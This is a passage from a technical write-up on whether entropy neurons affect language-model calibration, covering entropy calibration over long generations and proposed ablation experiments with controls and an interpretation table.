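The results show that post-training leaves these neurons' output weights almost unchanged. To test whether the neurons contribute to the difference in confidence, a researcher could run both models on the same questions and record the activations, then set the neurons in the post-trained model to their base-model values and see whether the calibration gap shrinks. Repeating this with matched control neurons would show whether any improvement is specific to entropy neurons.

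The gap may also come from components that act more selectively. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence accurately and found that confident errors fell by more than 90%, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The paper concludes that this training does not simply rescale all confidence. An entropy neuron could contribute to such a change only if its activation came to depend more closely on whether the answer was likely to be wrong.

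### Confidence over long generations

The tests described so far measure calibration one prediction at a time, usually on text written by people. When a model writes a long passage, each prediction also depends on tokens the model generated earlier. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies a different kind of calibration for this setting. A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy over its own generations equals its average loss on human text.

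They tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed roughly constant or fell slightly as the passage went on, but the entropy of the models' own generations kept rising. Larger models did better on code, but not much better on articles and stories.

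Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulated errors. If a model occasionally picks a strange token, that token becomes part of the context and makes the next predictions less certain. They cite an earlier theoretical result that if a model's predictions differ from the true distribution by a KL divergence of ε, its entropy at step t can be off by as much as ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the possible error is 0.11 at the first step and about 1 at step 100. So a model can be nearly calibrated on each token of human text, yet its entropy can drift far from the correct value when it generates its own.

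A neuron might therefore improve one kind of calibration and worsen the other. Suppose an entropy neuron makes next-token predictions on human text less overconfident. During generation, the same neuron makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, and each of these can make its later predictions worse. Since the base models already had too much entropy in long passages, more activity from the neuron could raise it further.

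Lowering the temperature during generation reduces entropy but raises the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning involves the same trade-off and left the largest models with too little entropy. So an entropy neuron might worsen entropy calibration in a base model but improve it in the instruction-tuned version. To test this, a researcher would need to ablate the neuron while the model generates text and compare the model's entropy with its loss on human text under the same ablation.

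### A direct test

For a direct test, a researcher would plot an intact base model's calibration curves on held-out text, where confidence is the probability of the top next token, and on multiple-choice questions, where it is the probability of the chosen answer. The researcher would then mean-ablate the entropy neurons, one at a time and as a group, using means from separate text of the same kind, and plot both curves again.

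The test needs a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions with 70% confidence, their accuracy will typically differ from 70% by almost five percentage points by chance. Ten such bins would give an ECE of nearly 0.04 without any miscalibration. Running the intact and ablated models on the same tokens removes much of this noise from the comparison.

The controls should include random sets of final-layer neurons and sets matched for the norm of their usual output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) shows why several controls are useful. Removing a direction associated with one kind of failure lowered a model's accuracy on 300 medical questions by 3.9 percentage points. Removing each of ten random directions did less damage, but the worst still lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Comparing with that one alone would have made the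 effect look much less specific.

The researcher would also refit the temperature after ablation and repeat the ablation with the LayerNorm scale frozen. For token frequency neurons, they would instead freeze the logits along the frequency direction. The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes if the same changes don't appear in the controls.

| Result of ablation | Likely interpretation |
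|---|---|
| ECE and loss rise, but a new temperature restores both | The neurons provide a fixed amount of spread |
| ECE and loss rise, and remain higher with a new temperature | The neurons adjust confidence to suit the text |
| Loss rises, but calibration stays the same on every kind of text | The neurons help the model choose between answers |
| Calibration improves and loss falls | The neurons make the model's confidence worse on this data |

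If the neurons work through LayerNorm, freezing the scale should remove most of the change in calibration. Repeating the test on the post-trained model would show whether neurons that calibrate a base model on ordinary text still improve calibration when the post-trained model answers questions, where a model that is right 70% of the time may well report 95% confidence.
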